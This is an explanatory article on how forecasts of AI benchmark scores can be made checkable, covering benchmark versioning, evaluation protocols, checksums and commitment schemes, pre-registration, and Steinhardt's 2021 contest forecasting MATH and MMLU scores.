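# Frozen Benchmarks and Dated Criteria: How Forecasts of AI Capabilities Are Made Checkable

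## What an outsider needs in order to check an AI forecast

An AI capability forecast predicts what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do by some future date. Researchers, AI companies, survey organisers and traders on prediction markets publish such forecasts, and governments and firms use them to plan. Many forecasts concern benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to measure AI systems. MMLU, one of the best known, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and the score is the share that a system answers correctly. Scores on MMLU rose from about 43% for OpenAI's GPT-3 when the test appeared in 2020 to 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND.

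Forecasts about benchmarks can be checked fairly soon, which is an advantage over predictions of "human-level AI". Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters may do well on short-range questions, such as whether a system will pass 90% on MMLU by 2025, but still do badly on distant questions with vague targets. Even a number and a date may not be enough for an outsider, meaning someone who neither made the forecast nor ran the test, to check a forecast. The outsider also has to know what would have counted as success and be able to see the evidence.

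### From a vague forecast to a checkable one

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said he expected AI to be writing 90% of the code within three to six months. The forecast had a number and a deadline, but people still disagreed about whether it came true. Some seven months later, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* read it charitably, as a claim about Anthropic's own code. AI had written something like 50% of the lines that engineers merged into the company's shared code, but probably closer to 90% if the count included everything useful, even scripts run once and thrown away. Amodei told an interviewer that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added that it held "on many teams". Redwood concluded that the prediction had failed, based partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, which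 no outsider can consult.

A year after the original remark, Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), a post on a technology blog, gave a more favorable verdict, saying that AI might well be generating 90% or more of the lines of code that people were producing that day. The two verdicts are compatible because Redwood assessed one company's code shortly after the deadline, while Daring Fireball assessed code in general several months later.

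Suppose a forecaster says AI will soon match professional programmers. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) call a question at this stage a proto-question, meaning that its general meaning is clear but its wording is too loose for anyone to settle it objectively. They built a system for writing questions about world events that drafted 14,073 proto-questions, rewrote each with precise criteria, and kept only 1,499 after checks for quality, ambiguity and duplication. The programming forecast needs to be rewritten and checked in the same way.

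The forecaster has to start by choosing a test, since nobody can measure "matching programmers" in general. An invented example is CodeFix, a benchmark of 500 faulty programs with automatic checks for whether a repair works. A forecast about CodeFix scores is more precise, but it no longer covers skills such as designing a large program or working out what a client wants. A system could pass every CodeFix task and still be very bad at both.

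CodeFix's maintainers will probably find and correct mistakes in it, so the forecaster also has to name a benchmark version, meaning one identifiable state of the tasks, answers and scoring code. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), recommends labels such as v1.0.0. A change in the first digit marks a significant design change, and a change in the last marks a bug fix.

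An outsider needs to know which systems a forecast covers, because "AI" could mean only models that the public can use or could also include those a company keeps to itself. Sarma and colleagues describe how Meta submitted an "experimental" version of its Llama 4 Maverick to LM Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes. Meta had tuned that version for conversational style, and it differed substantially from the model the company released. A forecast of "Llama 4's rank" would therefore have had two answers, one for each version.

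The forecaster must also specify the evaluation protocol, which covers the prompts, tools, number of attempts, computing budget and scoring method. Evaluators usually state the budget in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. For programming tasks, the protocol also covers the scaffold, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through several steps.

"Match" implies a comparison, so somebody has to give CodeFix to professional programmers under similar conditions. If they solve 85% of the tasks, that is the threshold. "Soon" becomes 31 December 2027, with a note on whether the model must be released, the test run or the score published by that date.

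That leaves the source of the score and the resolver, the person or body that decides whether the forecast came true. Both can fail. An expert checked 100 of the questions from Bosse and colleagues by hand and found three that needed annulling, two of them because the sources that the criteria allowed never published the data. The automated resolver, a group of AI agents, made four errors on the same 100 questions. One question in the wider set was whether a US government web page would list certain grants between two dates. One model checked a later version of the page and resolved the question based on a "last updated" stamp that fell between those dates. Another fetched archived copies from the right period.

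Resolution criteria are the rule, written beforehand, that decides how a forecast question comes out. For CodeFix they might read:

> By 31 December 2027, an evaluator named here will have published a score of at least 85.0% (425 of 500 tasks) on CodeFix v1.0.0 for a model that the public can use. The score must come from one attempt per task, with the evaluator's standard scaffold and at most 1 million tokens per task. The resolver, also named here, will read the evaluator's results page at noon UTC on 1 January 2028. If the evaluator has published no CodeFix v1.0.0 results by then, the resolver will annul the question.

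Real rules are about this fussy when money depends on them. Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?* reproduces one from the prediction market Polymarket. The resolver opens the LM Arena leaderboard at noon Eastern Time on 31 December 2025, leaves on "style control" (a setting that adjusts the ratings for the style of the answers), and finds the model with the highest score. If two companies tie, the one whose name comes first in the alphabet wins. The tie-break is arbitrary, but it does no harm because traders knew about it before they bet.

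### What goes into a score

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, sets out the ingredients of a benchmark score in one line. In a shortened form it reads:

$$Y = h_{b,v}(\theta_{m,t};\, p, r, j) + \varepsilon$$

Y is the observed score. The letters in the subscripts and after the semicolon mark what produced it: the model *m*, the benchmark *b* and its version *v*, the prompting or agent protocol *p*, the computing budget *r* for running the model, the judge or scoring procedure *j*, and the date *t*. (The evaluation protocol, in the wider sense used above, includes *p*, *r* and *j*.) θ is the model's underlying ability on that date, which nobody observes directly and which may comprise several abilities. The function *h* describes how a benchmark version turns ability into a score under a given protocol, budget and judge, and ε is the remaining error. In Costa's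 full notation, Y and ε carry all seven letters as subscripts because every combination has its own score and error.

Costa's equation keeps track of these quantities, but Costa does not estimate any of them. The equation is useful because it shows that anyone who reads rising scores as rising ability is assuming that *v*, *p*, *r* and *j* stayed constant, or that someone corrected for the changes.

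Experiments from 2026 show how much the protocol, the budget and the scoring can matter. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Raising the limit from the usual 1 million tokens to 10 million increased the average score by 11.7 percentage points, though the sample was only 12 problems and the gain varied a great deal between models. On SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test, going from about 16 million tokens to 30 million added only 0.3 points, but letting the models submit further answers after their first one added 14.4.

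The scaffold can change which model looks best, even when the tasks and models stay the same. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three models on the same tasks in four scaffolds. Switching scaffolds moved the same model's average reward by up to 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1. OpenAI's GPT-4o tied with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one scaffold and came last in another. Each combination of model and scaffold had only 15 tasks, so the exact figures are rough. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), which also held tasks and models fixed, measured how far different scaffolds agree on the ranking of models. Agreement was 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.151 on OnlineMind2Web, so a forecaster cannot assume that the scaffold is unimportant or that it always matters.

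Scoring also adds variation to the results. An evaluator's software has to extract the final answer from the model's text, and *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes how two extractors can give identical text different scores. A tight length limit can cut a response off before it reaches the answer, which makes the model look unable to solve the problem.

### One set of answers, two verdicts

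Take the CodeFix forecast again and leave out the version number. All the figures in this example are invented. In December 2027 a model attempts the 500 tasks and solves 400 of them, a score of 80.0%. The sampling error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.80 \times 0.20}{500}} \approx 0.018,$$

or about 1.8 percentage points. It describes how much the score would typically vary if someone drew a fresh set of 500 tasks from a large pool of similar ones. NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes accuracy on one fixed benchmark from accuracy across that wider pool. The CodeFix forecast is about the fixed benchmark. On those 500 tasks the threshold is 425 and the model has 400, so the forecast fails.

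The maintainers then discover that 40 tasks are faulty because their automatic checks reject correct repairs. The model had failed all 40. The maintainers withdraw these tasks and rescore the model's existing answers. Its score is now 400 out of 460, or 87.0%, so the forecast passes.

More tasks of the same quality would shrink the sampling error but not this gap, which comes from a change in the test. The gap also depends on which tasks the maintainers withdraw. If the model had solved 32 of the 40 withdrawn tasks, its usual rate, its new score would have been 368 out of 460, which is still 80.0%. The threshold on the shorter test is 391, so the forecast passes if the model had solved no more than nine of the withdrawn tasks. That is the more likely case when the withdrawn tasks have checks that reject correct work.

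The corrected test is probably the better measure of skill, but it does not necessarily give the true verdict on the forecast, because 85% is easier to reach on it. Scoring 85% on the old version meant solving 425 of the 460 sound tasks, or 92.4% of them, since the other 40 were impossible. On the new version, it means solving only 85% of the tasks, all of them sound. A forecaster who had noticed the faults in advance could sensibly have given quite different probabilities to a score of 85% on each version.

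A forecaster who has fixed nothing leaves other choices open besides the version. Each row below is a separate invented case in which the forecast is 85%.

| Choice left open | Reading that rescues the forecast | Reading that sinks it |
|---|---|---|
| Version | 400 of 460 tasks: 87.0% | 400 of 500 tasks: 80.0% |
| Attempts allowed | Any of five attempts may succeed: 430 of 500, 86.0% | One attempt per task: 400 of 500, 80.0% |
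| Date | The evaluator ran the test on 20 December 2027 | The evaluator published the score on 9 January 2028 |
| Source | The developer reports 86% | An outside evaluator reports 81% |
| Rounding | 424 of 500 is 84.8%, which rounds to 85% | 84.8% is less than 85% |

Evaluators use the term pass@k when a task counts as solved if any of *k* attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *q*, at least one of *k* succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*. A task that the model solves one time in three therefore has a 33% chance of counting as solved under pass@1 and an 87% chance under pass@5. Both scores are legitimate, but a reader who sees only "86%" in a headline can't tell which one it is.

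The source matters because reports often conflict. Sarma and colleagues note that third-party evaluations often produce substantially lower scores than the developers' own. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results and examined the 181 groups in which more than one organisation had reported the same measure. In 51.9% of these groups, the scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold, which makes no allowance for sampling error. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported any result, so disagreement between parties could not be detected.

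Even in good faith, a forecaster and a critic will each naturally interpret the result in favor of their own side. If the forecaster wrote nothing down before the result came in, neither can show that the other is wrong.

### Rereading, rerunning and recomputing

An outsider can check a forecast in three ways, and each calls for different materials.

The easiest check is to reread the published result and compare it with the resolution criteria. An outsider needs a dated copy of the forecast and its criteria, the result as the named source published it, and labels precise enough to show that the forecast and the result concern the same version and protocol. The work is quick when these exist. The expert who checked questions for Bosse and colleagues needed an average of 13 minutes for each, with AI assistance. Poor labels are the usual problem. Reuel and colleagues give the example of a claim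 that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH, a mathematics benchmark. The figure is the accuracy that the firm Artificial Analysis reported on MATH-500, a smaller set of problems, so it cannot settle a forecast about the full benchmark.

Someone who only rereads has to trust that the score is right. To check it, they have to rerun the test, which requires the right version of the tasks, answers and scoring code, the exact model, the scaffold and prompts, every setting, and money for computing. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to record the model version, the company serving it, the identifier of the exact code they ran, and all the settings, and to keep complete logs of the model's inputs and outputs.

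Few published results come close to providing what an outsider needs to rerun them. Reuel and colleagues listed the minimum information required for a rerun, including the limit on output length and the "temperature", which controls how much chance enters the model's choice of words. Of the results they examined, 96.5% lacked at least one item on the list. Every result from tests of AI agents lacked the plan and the limits of the evaluation. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

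Even with good records, an outsider may be unable to repeat a test because the model is no longer available. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes an attempt to retest 12 models on Indian financial regulation. Only 11 could be rerun, because new access keys no longer worked for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reruns used a uniform output limit and, for some models, a different provider. Ten models' scores shifted by up to 4.2 points, and the remaining model's score rose by 10.6. Maintainers may also withhold the tasks to prevent contamination, which is the presence of test items in a model's training data, and an outsider then needs their cooperation.

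When a model is no longer available, saved logs of its outputs can partly make up for the loss. An outsider can rescore the old answers under a corrected rule, as the CodeFix maintainers did. *The Double Measurement Confound* includes a real case, in which the researchers ran published records of agents' work through a benchmark's scoring code without calling any model. Rescoring can expose a faulty scorer, but it cannot show what the model would have done with a larger budget.

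Recomputing a forecast means checking whether the forecaster's number follows from the stated data and method. An outsider can do this before anyone knows the outcome, but needs the data as they stood on the day of the forecast, the code, the numerical assumptions, and any random seed (the starting value that makes a simulation repeatable). Recomputing may reveal a coding error that rereading or rerunning would not reveal, even when the forecast came true by luck.

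Costa's study provides such a package, with 26 data tables, the analysis scripts and a single entry point that rebuilds every figure and the manuscript. Outsiders rarely get the chance to rerun a forecast like this, or rarely take it. Sarma and colleagues observe that influential models of when human-level AI will arrive typically come from a single team or person, and that independent researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce their results or look for coding errors. Some forecasts also have no calculation behind them. When a person just judges that 85% is likely, an outsider can at most recompute how a survey combined that judgement with other people's, and only if the organisers publish the individual answers.

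## How datasets, criteria and forecasts are fixed in time

An outsider checking a forecast needs to know that any record behind it is the same one the forecaster used and that it existed before anyone knew the outcome. Most tools establish only one of these. Matching checksums show that two files are identical but not how old they are, and a dated blog post shows when a forecast appeared but doesn't prevent later changes to the test it refers to.

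### Data and scoring code

A version number is the simplest label, and it depends on the maintainers' judgement about which changes matter. Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning* gives the versioning rules for more than 200 tests that run on Inspect AI, evaluation software from the UK's AI Security Institute. Each test has a number and a letter, such as 3-A. Maintainers raise the number when a change could affect a model's score, for example a bug fix, new data, a different prompt or new scoring logic. They change the letter when users have to call the test in a different way. LM Evaluation Harness is another widely used package. Its guide, *Your First Task*, has a looser rule that contributors raise the version after any "breaking change" and note it in a changelog.

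MLE-Bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, moved from version 3-A to 4-B within a week in February 2026. The new version raised the time limit to six minutes per task. Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* warns that if an old model was tested on 3-A and a new one on 4-B, the extra time could explain some or all of the improvement. To compare the models on the same version, evaluators can rerun the old model on 4-B, or install the old package and run the new model on 3-A. The second option doesn't always work, because installing older code does not bring back missing data. The maintainers had created 3-A because one of the competitions in the test, about right whales, was no longer available.

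Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets in repositories that use Git, a system that records each set of changes as a "commit". Git computes a commit's identifier from the files and their earlier history, so any change produces a different identifier. According to Hugging Face's *Loading methods*, users can request a dataset at a particular commit or tag. A tag is a name that maintainers attach to a commit and can later move, so a commit identifier is more exact. Users who request neither get whatever is on the "main" branch that day.

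With this default, a test's data can change while its version number stays the same. The worked examples in the LM Evaluation Harness guide give a dataset's name and version 1.0 of the test, but no commit, so the dataset's owners could correct some answers and the test would still be labelled 1.0. Contributors can prevent this by adding the commit to the settings that the harness passes to the dataset loader.

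Commit identifiers are poor evidence of dates, because Git takes the date from the committer's own computer and the committer can change it. They also don't guarantee that data stays available. Hugging Face's *Storage limits* describes a "super-squash", which irreversibly compresses a repository's history into a single commit, so an outsider could have the exact identifier of a dataset that no longer exists. Outsiders should keep their own copies even of open repositories, such as the one used by METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, to publish its data.

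Outsiders can check their copy of a benchmark with a checksum, a short string that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, a common method, gives 64 characters for a file of any size, and changing one comma gives a completely different string. If an outsider's copy of CodeFix (the invented benchmark from the previous section) has the checksum that the maintainers published, it is the same file, wherever it came from. A mismatch does not necessarily mean that the tasks differ, because saving the same 500 tasks in another format also changes the checksum. Nor does a match show that the tasks are good, since a checksum can also be computed for the version of CodeFix with 40 faulty tasks.

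An archive can give a deposit an independent date and a permanent name, usually a DOI (digital object identifier). Hugging Face's *Introducing DOI* (2022) announced DOIs for dataset owners on that site. DataCite, which registers DOIs, explains in *DOI Persistence* that nobody can delete a registered DOI, but owners may still delete or retract the content behind it. The safest archive is probably one that keeps its own copy and doesn't let depositors remove it by themselves.

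A forecast also needs to specify the version of the scoring code. LM Evaluation Harness' *Migration Guide* lists a new scoring pipeline among the changes between versions 0.4 and 0.5, so "scored with LM Evaluation Harness" is not precise enough. Even a small change in a release number can matter, because Inspect Evals' *Versioning and Changelog Policy* counts a fix to a scorer as a "patch", which changes only the last digit of the package's number. In the CodeFix example, faulty checks accounted for the difference between 80% and 87%.

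Forecasters can keep software updates from changing a benchmark's scores by pinning the software environment, which means recording the exact version of every package or saving the whole setup as a container image, a packaged copy that others can run. Pinning doesn't cover software that runs elsewhere. For example, if the scorer sends answers to a company's language model for grading, the company can still change or withdraw that model.

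### Dating the forecast

Someone other than the forecaster has to timestamp the forecast and its resolution criteria.

| Record | What an outsider can establish | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Public post | Readers could see the forecast from that day, if someone else archived it | The author may have edited the live page since |
| Numbered preprint version | The server dated this version and kept the earlier ones | The forecast or its criteria may have changed between versions |
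| Registry entry | The registry received this plan on this date | The author may have other entries that nobody can see |
| Forecasting platform's log | The forecaster entered each probability at a known time | The wording of the question may have changed, unless the platform logs that too |
| Published hash | The forecaster had this exact file by the date of publication | Nobody can read the forecast until the forecaster reveals it |

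Preprints need particular care because people tend to cite them without the version number. If the first version predicts "expert-level programming" and the third, posted after a major model release, defines this as scoring 85% on CodeFix, the definition dates only from the third version.

*When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) studies whether language models can improve on existing forecasts of world events. For 4,454 questions from prediction markets and forecasting crowds, the researchers took probabilities from platform logs, which outsiders with the same logs can check. They used the latest probability available at or before a chosen date and never filled a gap with a later one.

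The language models' own forecasts in that study are less securely dated. Tiwari and colleagues generated them in a backtest, a test of a forecasting method on past data whose outcomes are already known. The models' training data ended at least 31 days before each question's forecast date. The researchers recorded hashes of the forecasts and prompts, but a hash made after the event can only show that the file hasn't changed since. They acknowledge that their precautions reduce the risk that a model had already seen the outcome but can't rule it out.

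### Committing to a forecast before revealing it

Sometimes a forecaster wants a dated record but doesn't want anyone to read it yet, perhaps because rivals would copy it or because it draws on confidential information. Cryptographic commitment makes this possible:

1. The forecaster writes a file with the forecast and its resolution criteria, for example "70% that the CodeFix question resolves yes", and adds a long random string called a salt.
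2. A program computes the file's hash. This is a checksum from a function such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same result.
3. The forecaster publishes the hash somewhere that gives it an independent date, and keeps the file.
4. After the deadline, the forecaster publishes the file. Anyone can compute its hash and compare it with the published one.

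Without the salt, a reader who guessed the wording could find the forecast by hashing the sentence with every whole percentage from 0 to 100 and seeing which hash matched, which takes a computer less than a second. The forecaster also has to store the file carefully. If a text editor changes a single space, the hash will no longer match, and an honest forecaster will appear to have altered the forecast.

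A serious weakness of commitment is that a forecaster can commit to every possible outcome and later reveal only the correct prediction. Suppose someone writes ten files, each predicting that the best CodeFix score will fall in a different ten-point range, and publishes the ten hashes from ten accounts. One file has to be right, and if the forecaster reveals only that one, it looks like an impressive forecast with a valid timestamp. Using several yes-or-no questions doesn't make this much harder. Ten questions have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations of answers, so 1,024 hashes guarantee one perfect record.

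A forecaster can register hashes of many different forecasts and later reveal only the ones that came true. Better cryptography won't prevent this, because every hash is genuine. The register has to show all entries and who made them, and readers should count any entry the forecaster never reveals as a failure. Registries that allow private entries have the same problem if authors can choose which ones to make public.

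*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) describes a system that scores AI agents on their forecasts of world events and records their commitments on a blockchain, a public ledger that anyone can inspect. Each round has about seven yes-or-no questions from Polymarket. An agent hashes its probabilities together with the round's number and a 32-byte salt, and submits the hash before a deadline. Later it reveals the probabilities and the salt, and a program on the ledger checks them by recomputing the hash. This prevents other agents from copying a forecast before the deadline and the agent from changing it afterwards. Forecasts about AI could use the same method.

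The system accepts one commitment per agent per round. This only partly solves the problem of rival forecasts, because any address on the network can register as an agent, so one person could submit ten forecasts from ten addresses. All ten would stay visible, which is an improvement on private hashes, but readers couldn't tell from the ledger that they had the same owner. Users must also still trust a resolver, because the outcomes come from the same settlement records that Polymarket uses.

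*Foresight Arena* has no live results yet. According to the introduction, all the numerical results come from the ledger, but those in the results section come from a simulation of 50 rounds in which names such as "claude-opus-4-5" are placeholders. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov promise live results in a later revision, which anyone will be able to check against the ledger.

### Pre-registration and the reuse of test data

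Forecasters can also pre-register their method, which means depositing a dated record of a prediction or analysis plan before anyone knows the outcome. Pre-registration has become common in experimental psychology, medicine and economics, where researchers fill in a form on a site such as the Open Science Framework (OSF) or AsPredicted and receive a time-stamped document. They can publish it at once or keep it private until later.

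*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) adapts pre-registration for researchers who build models to predict outcomes from data. These researchers usually fit several models on a training set, choose one using a validation set, and measure it once on a test set. If the result is disappointing, they may be tempted to adjust the model and test it again. The second score will probably be higher, but it is no longer a fair estimate of how the model would do on new data.

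Researchers can also get a better result by changing the question. Hofman and colleagues illustrate this with two predictions about the spread of social media posts, using the same dataset and model specification. Predicting whether a post would get at least ten reposts was close to 100% accurate, mainly because very few posts get that many. Predicting the number of reposts explained only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tried both could publish only the first result.

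The protocol has two phases. Researchers complete phase A before training any model, stating the research question, the outcome and inputs, how they will construct the training and test data, how they will filter or transform the data, the measure of success, and the simpler methods they will compare against. They complete phase B after training and validation but before the test, recording the final method and its settings, any additional analyses they plan, any changes since phase A, and whether they have already accessed the test data.

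A capability forecaster could use the same two phases. Phase A would specify CodeFix v1.0.0, the score to predict, which older models' results go into the trend, and a simple baseline such as "the best score stays where it is". In Phase B, the forecaster would deposit the fitted curve and the code before the new results came out.

Hofman and colleagues tried the protocol with six PhD students in 90-minute sessions. The task was to predict depression in teenagers from a 2016 survey, with 12 possible outcome variables and 24 possible predictors. Beforehand, the students received a copy of the training data with the outcomes shuffled, so they could examine each variable without seeing which predictors worked.

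Several students found it hard to commit to a plan. One wanted to register two versions of the problem, and others listed options instead of choosing one. Because of the protocol, at least one of them kept to a registered plan to fill in missing answers with the average, even after coming to prefer using the most common answer.

The interviews were less encouraging. When the researchers asked what the students would do if the test accuracy was lower than expected, three said they would stick to the plan. The other three described going back to the test data, for example to try different settings or combinations of inputs. Two students thought they should be able to keep updating their registration, which would defeat its purpose. Still, five of the six saw benefits in the protocol.

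The study was small and had no comparison group, so it can't show how much the protocol reduces reuse of test data. In these sessions, the researchers prevented early access by withholding the test data until the last stage; the form only records whether someone says they have looked at it. Nobody can look up future AI scores when forecasting them, but in a backtest a forecaster can keep adjusting a method until it matches the old scores.

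Some of the students worried that a researcher could register a plan, depart from it, and rely on nobody noticing. Hofman and colleagues share this concern and warn that registration could become an "unreliable signal for scientific rigor". Readers have to compare the finished work with the plan, which takes time. Careful researchers may also be more likely to register, in which case registered studies would look better even if registration did nothing to improve them.

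A stricter alternative is for reviewers to accept papers before the authors run their experiments. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS tried this at workshops in 2020 and 2021, but it requires enough qualified reviewers. Hofman and colleagues suggested a looser alternative, in which researchers commit both forms to the project's code repository. Dates in Git are easy to change, so this works only if the hosting site records when it received the commit. One of the students proposed also logging every step of data preparation and training.

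In 2024, researchers registered predictions about unreleased language models. For every question, Tiwari and colleagues recorded the dates of the data, hashes of the question and prompt, and the identifier of the code that generated the forecast. They also set aside 1,173 later questions as a "locked" set, which they did not use to choose their method. On the 4,974 development questions, the method clearly improved on the existing forecasts. On the locked set, the estimated gain was similar, but its 95% confidence interval included zero, so the improvement is less certain than the main result suggests.

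### Freezing a test that stays private

Maintainers who want to prevent contamination can freeze a test without publishing it. A custodian puts the tasks, answers and scoring code in one file, adds a salt and publishes the checksum before forecasters make their predictions. If the custodian later retires the test and releases the file, anyone can confirm it hasn't changed.

The salt is necessary when outsiders already know most of the file. Suppose the questions are public and only the answers are secret. Twenty multiple-choice questions with four options each have 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible answer keys. A modern graphics card can try them all within minutes, so someone could recover the answers from an unsalted checksum.

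Until the release, outsiders know only that the custodian has committed to some file. They have to take the custodian's word that the tasks are sound, that the published scores came from this file, and that no developer has seen it. Even an honest custodian can leak the test by using it, because testing a model that runs on its developer's servers requires sending the questions there.

A custodian could reduce the need for trust by publishing a separate salted checksum for each task and letting outsiders pick random tasks to inspect. If 40 of CodeFix's 500 tasks were faulty, a random sample of 20 would include at least one of them about 82% of the time. But the inspected tasks would no longer be secret, so a custodian can't do this often. The custodian could instead give the whole file to a second organisation, which could check the tasks and rerun some of the tests without making anything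 public.

A test's owner can also keep just part of it private. FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting agents, has published BTF-2, a set of 1,417 questions about world events in late 2025, with their resolution criteria and outcomes. It did not publish the accompanying frozen web search, which returns only pages from before each question's cutoff date. Outsiders have to email the company for access, and without it they can't check that the search excludes later information. They can check the public part, which is worth doing because the announcement counts 385 questions that resolved yes and 1,027 that resolved no, leaving five of the 1,417 unaccounted for.

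## The 2021 contest to predict scores on MATH and MMLU

In August 2021 the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of AI progress through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. The forecasters predicted how well the best AI system would do on four benchmarks as of 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025.

Two of the four benchmarks were MMLU and MATH. MATH is a set of high-school math competition problems that Steinhardt's group had helped to create, and the best system at the time solved 6.9% of them. Its creators had found that accuracy rose very slowly as models got larger, and they expected that real progress would take better algorithms as well as larger models. The other two benchmarks were Something Something v2, which tests video recognition, and adversarial CIFAR-10, which measures how well image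 classifiers handle pictures altered to fool them.

### The rules and the prizes

Forecasters entered a probability distribution over possible scores instead of a single number, so Steinhardt could check how surprising a result was as well as how far it was from the central estimate. A forecaster who puts 90% of the probability between 8% and 20% is badly wrong if the score is 50%, but not if it is 19%.

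The prizes were small. Each benchmark had $5,000 for all four years, with more of the money going to the later ones. With 60 to 70 participants, the average payout was about $80 per benchmark, or $20 for each yearly question. Only $3,000 of the contest's $30,000 was for 2022, and that also covered two questions about computing power. If Hypermind divided the $3,000 evenly among the questions, the MATH forecast for 2022 was worth less than $10 per person on average.

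In *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*, Steinhardt (2022) quotes the resolution criteria from matching questions on Metaculus, another forecasting site. The answer to each question was the highest score that any eligible model had achieved by 30 June. The model could be unreleased, but its score had to appear in a paper or an official announcement from an industry lab. On MATH, models could write out their working and train on anything except the test set. On MMLU, models trained specifically on the benchmark's data were ineligible. Steinhardt would settle unclear cases on MATH, and those on MMLU would be settled using a public leaderboard.

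These rules cover dates, sources and resolvers fairly well, but they set no limit on attempts or computing budget and don't address tools such as calculators.

### The first results

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 points |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 points |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 points |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 points |

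The results on MATH and MMLU both fell outside the range that the forecasters had given a 90% probability. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a paper on the dangers of AI, many of them had considered anything above 20% on MATH extremely unlikely. Adversarial CIFAR-10 was the only benchmark where progress was slower than forecast. This worried Steinhardt, who took it as a sign that AI's capabilities were improving faster than its safety.

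The 50.3% came from Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on mathematical and technical text. Google had Minerva produce many answers to each problem and graded only the most common one, which added almost 17 points to the roughly 33% it would have scored with one answer per problem. The contest had no rule on how many answers a model could produce, but the forecast of 12.7% was far too low either way.

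In the abstract of a 2022 talk, *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, Steinhardt called progress on MATH "much faster than predicted". The forecasters had given numbers for a particular test on a particular date, so it was clear that they had been wrong, without any argument about what they had meant. If they had written only that AI would "improve steadily at mathematics", they could have counted 50.3% as a success.

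It was less clear why. Perhaps the prizes were too small for anyone to try hard, or the forecasters weren't very good. Hypermind's software also limited how widely people could spread their probability, so some ranges may have been narrower than the forecasters wanted.

Two other forecasts help separate these explanations. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who had published his own predictions for the contest, was even further off on MATH than the Hypermind crowd. He later said that he would have given high scores more weight if the software had let him, but he thought it 90% likely that he would still have given a score above 50.3% less than a 5% chance. Steinhardt had also paid the forecasting group Samotsvety about $2,500 to forecast MATH scores in 2026 with a tool that had no such limits. Samotsvety gave about a one-in-four chance that the score would be above 50.3% by 2026, and Minerva reached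 50.3% four years before then.

The software therefore can't explain much of the error on MATH. It may explain some of the error on MMLU, where Lifland gave a 40% chance that the result would have fallen inside his 90% range if he could have chosen any distribution.

### The researchers who made no forecast

Steinhardt suspected that the typical machine-learning researcher would have done even worse than Hypermind's forecasters. His best evidence was his own reaction in August 2021, when he wrote that he was surprised that they predicted more than 50% on MATH by 2025. He also thought he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues did, and his students agreed. At least one person had told the group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

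This is plausible, but no one can score it as a forecast. Steinhardt had recorded his surprise without giving a number of his own, and he knew of no other researchers who had registered predictions. He acknowledged this and suggested that researchers who wanted to "defend their honor" should register forecasts for the following year.

### One day's difference

Google published the Minerva result on 30 June 2022, the day the first questions resolved. Steinhardt heard that this was a coincidence. The previous record was about 7%, so if the paper had come out a day later and he had gone by the publication date, the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high.

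Steinhardt might not have gone by the publication date, however. The criteria covered the highest performance "achieved" by 30 June and required a published report, but set no deadline for the report. Google must have run the test before publishing the paper, so if the paper had come out on 1 July, Steinhardt would have had to decide whether the result counted.

The contest's later dates gave some protection against an accident like this. The same forecasters had predicted 21% on MATH for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025. If Minerva had missed the first deadline, a contest with only that date could have made the forecasters look accurate, but with the later dates, Minerva's score would still have shown that the 2023 forecast was much too low.

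### Whether a calculator counts

In August 2023, a paper reported that GPT-4 scored 84.3% on MATH with Code Interpreter, a tool that lets the model write and run programs. The result came too late for the 2023 round but could have set the record for 2024. One reader of Steinhardt's second review found nothing in the Metaculus question that excluded it and asked whether it counted.

Someone who had helped collect human scores on MATH answered that calculators and scripts were not allowed, and that a comment from early 2022 had made this clear. But that comment was under a different Metaculus question, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021), which asked about the record by 2025. The respondent conceded that the question under discussion might not include the restriction.

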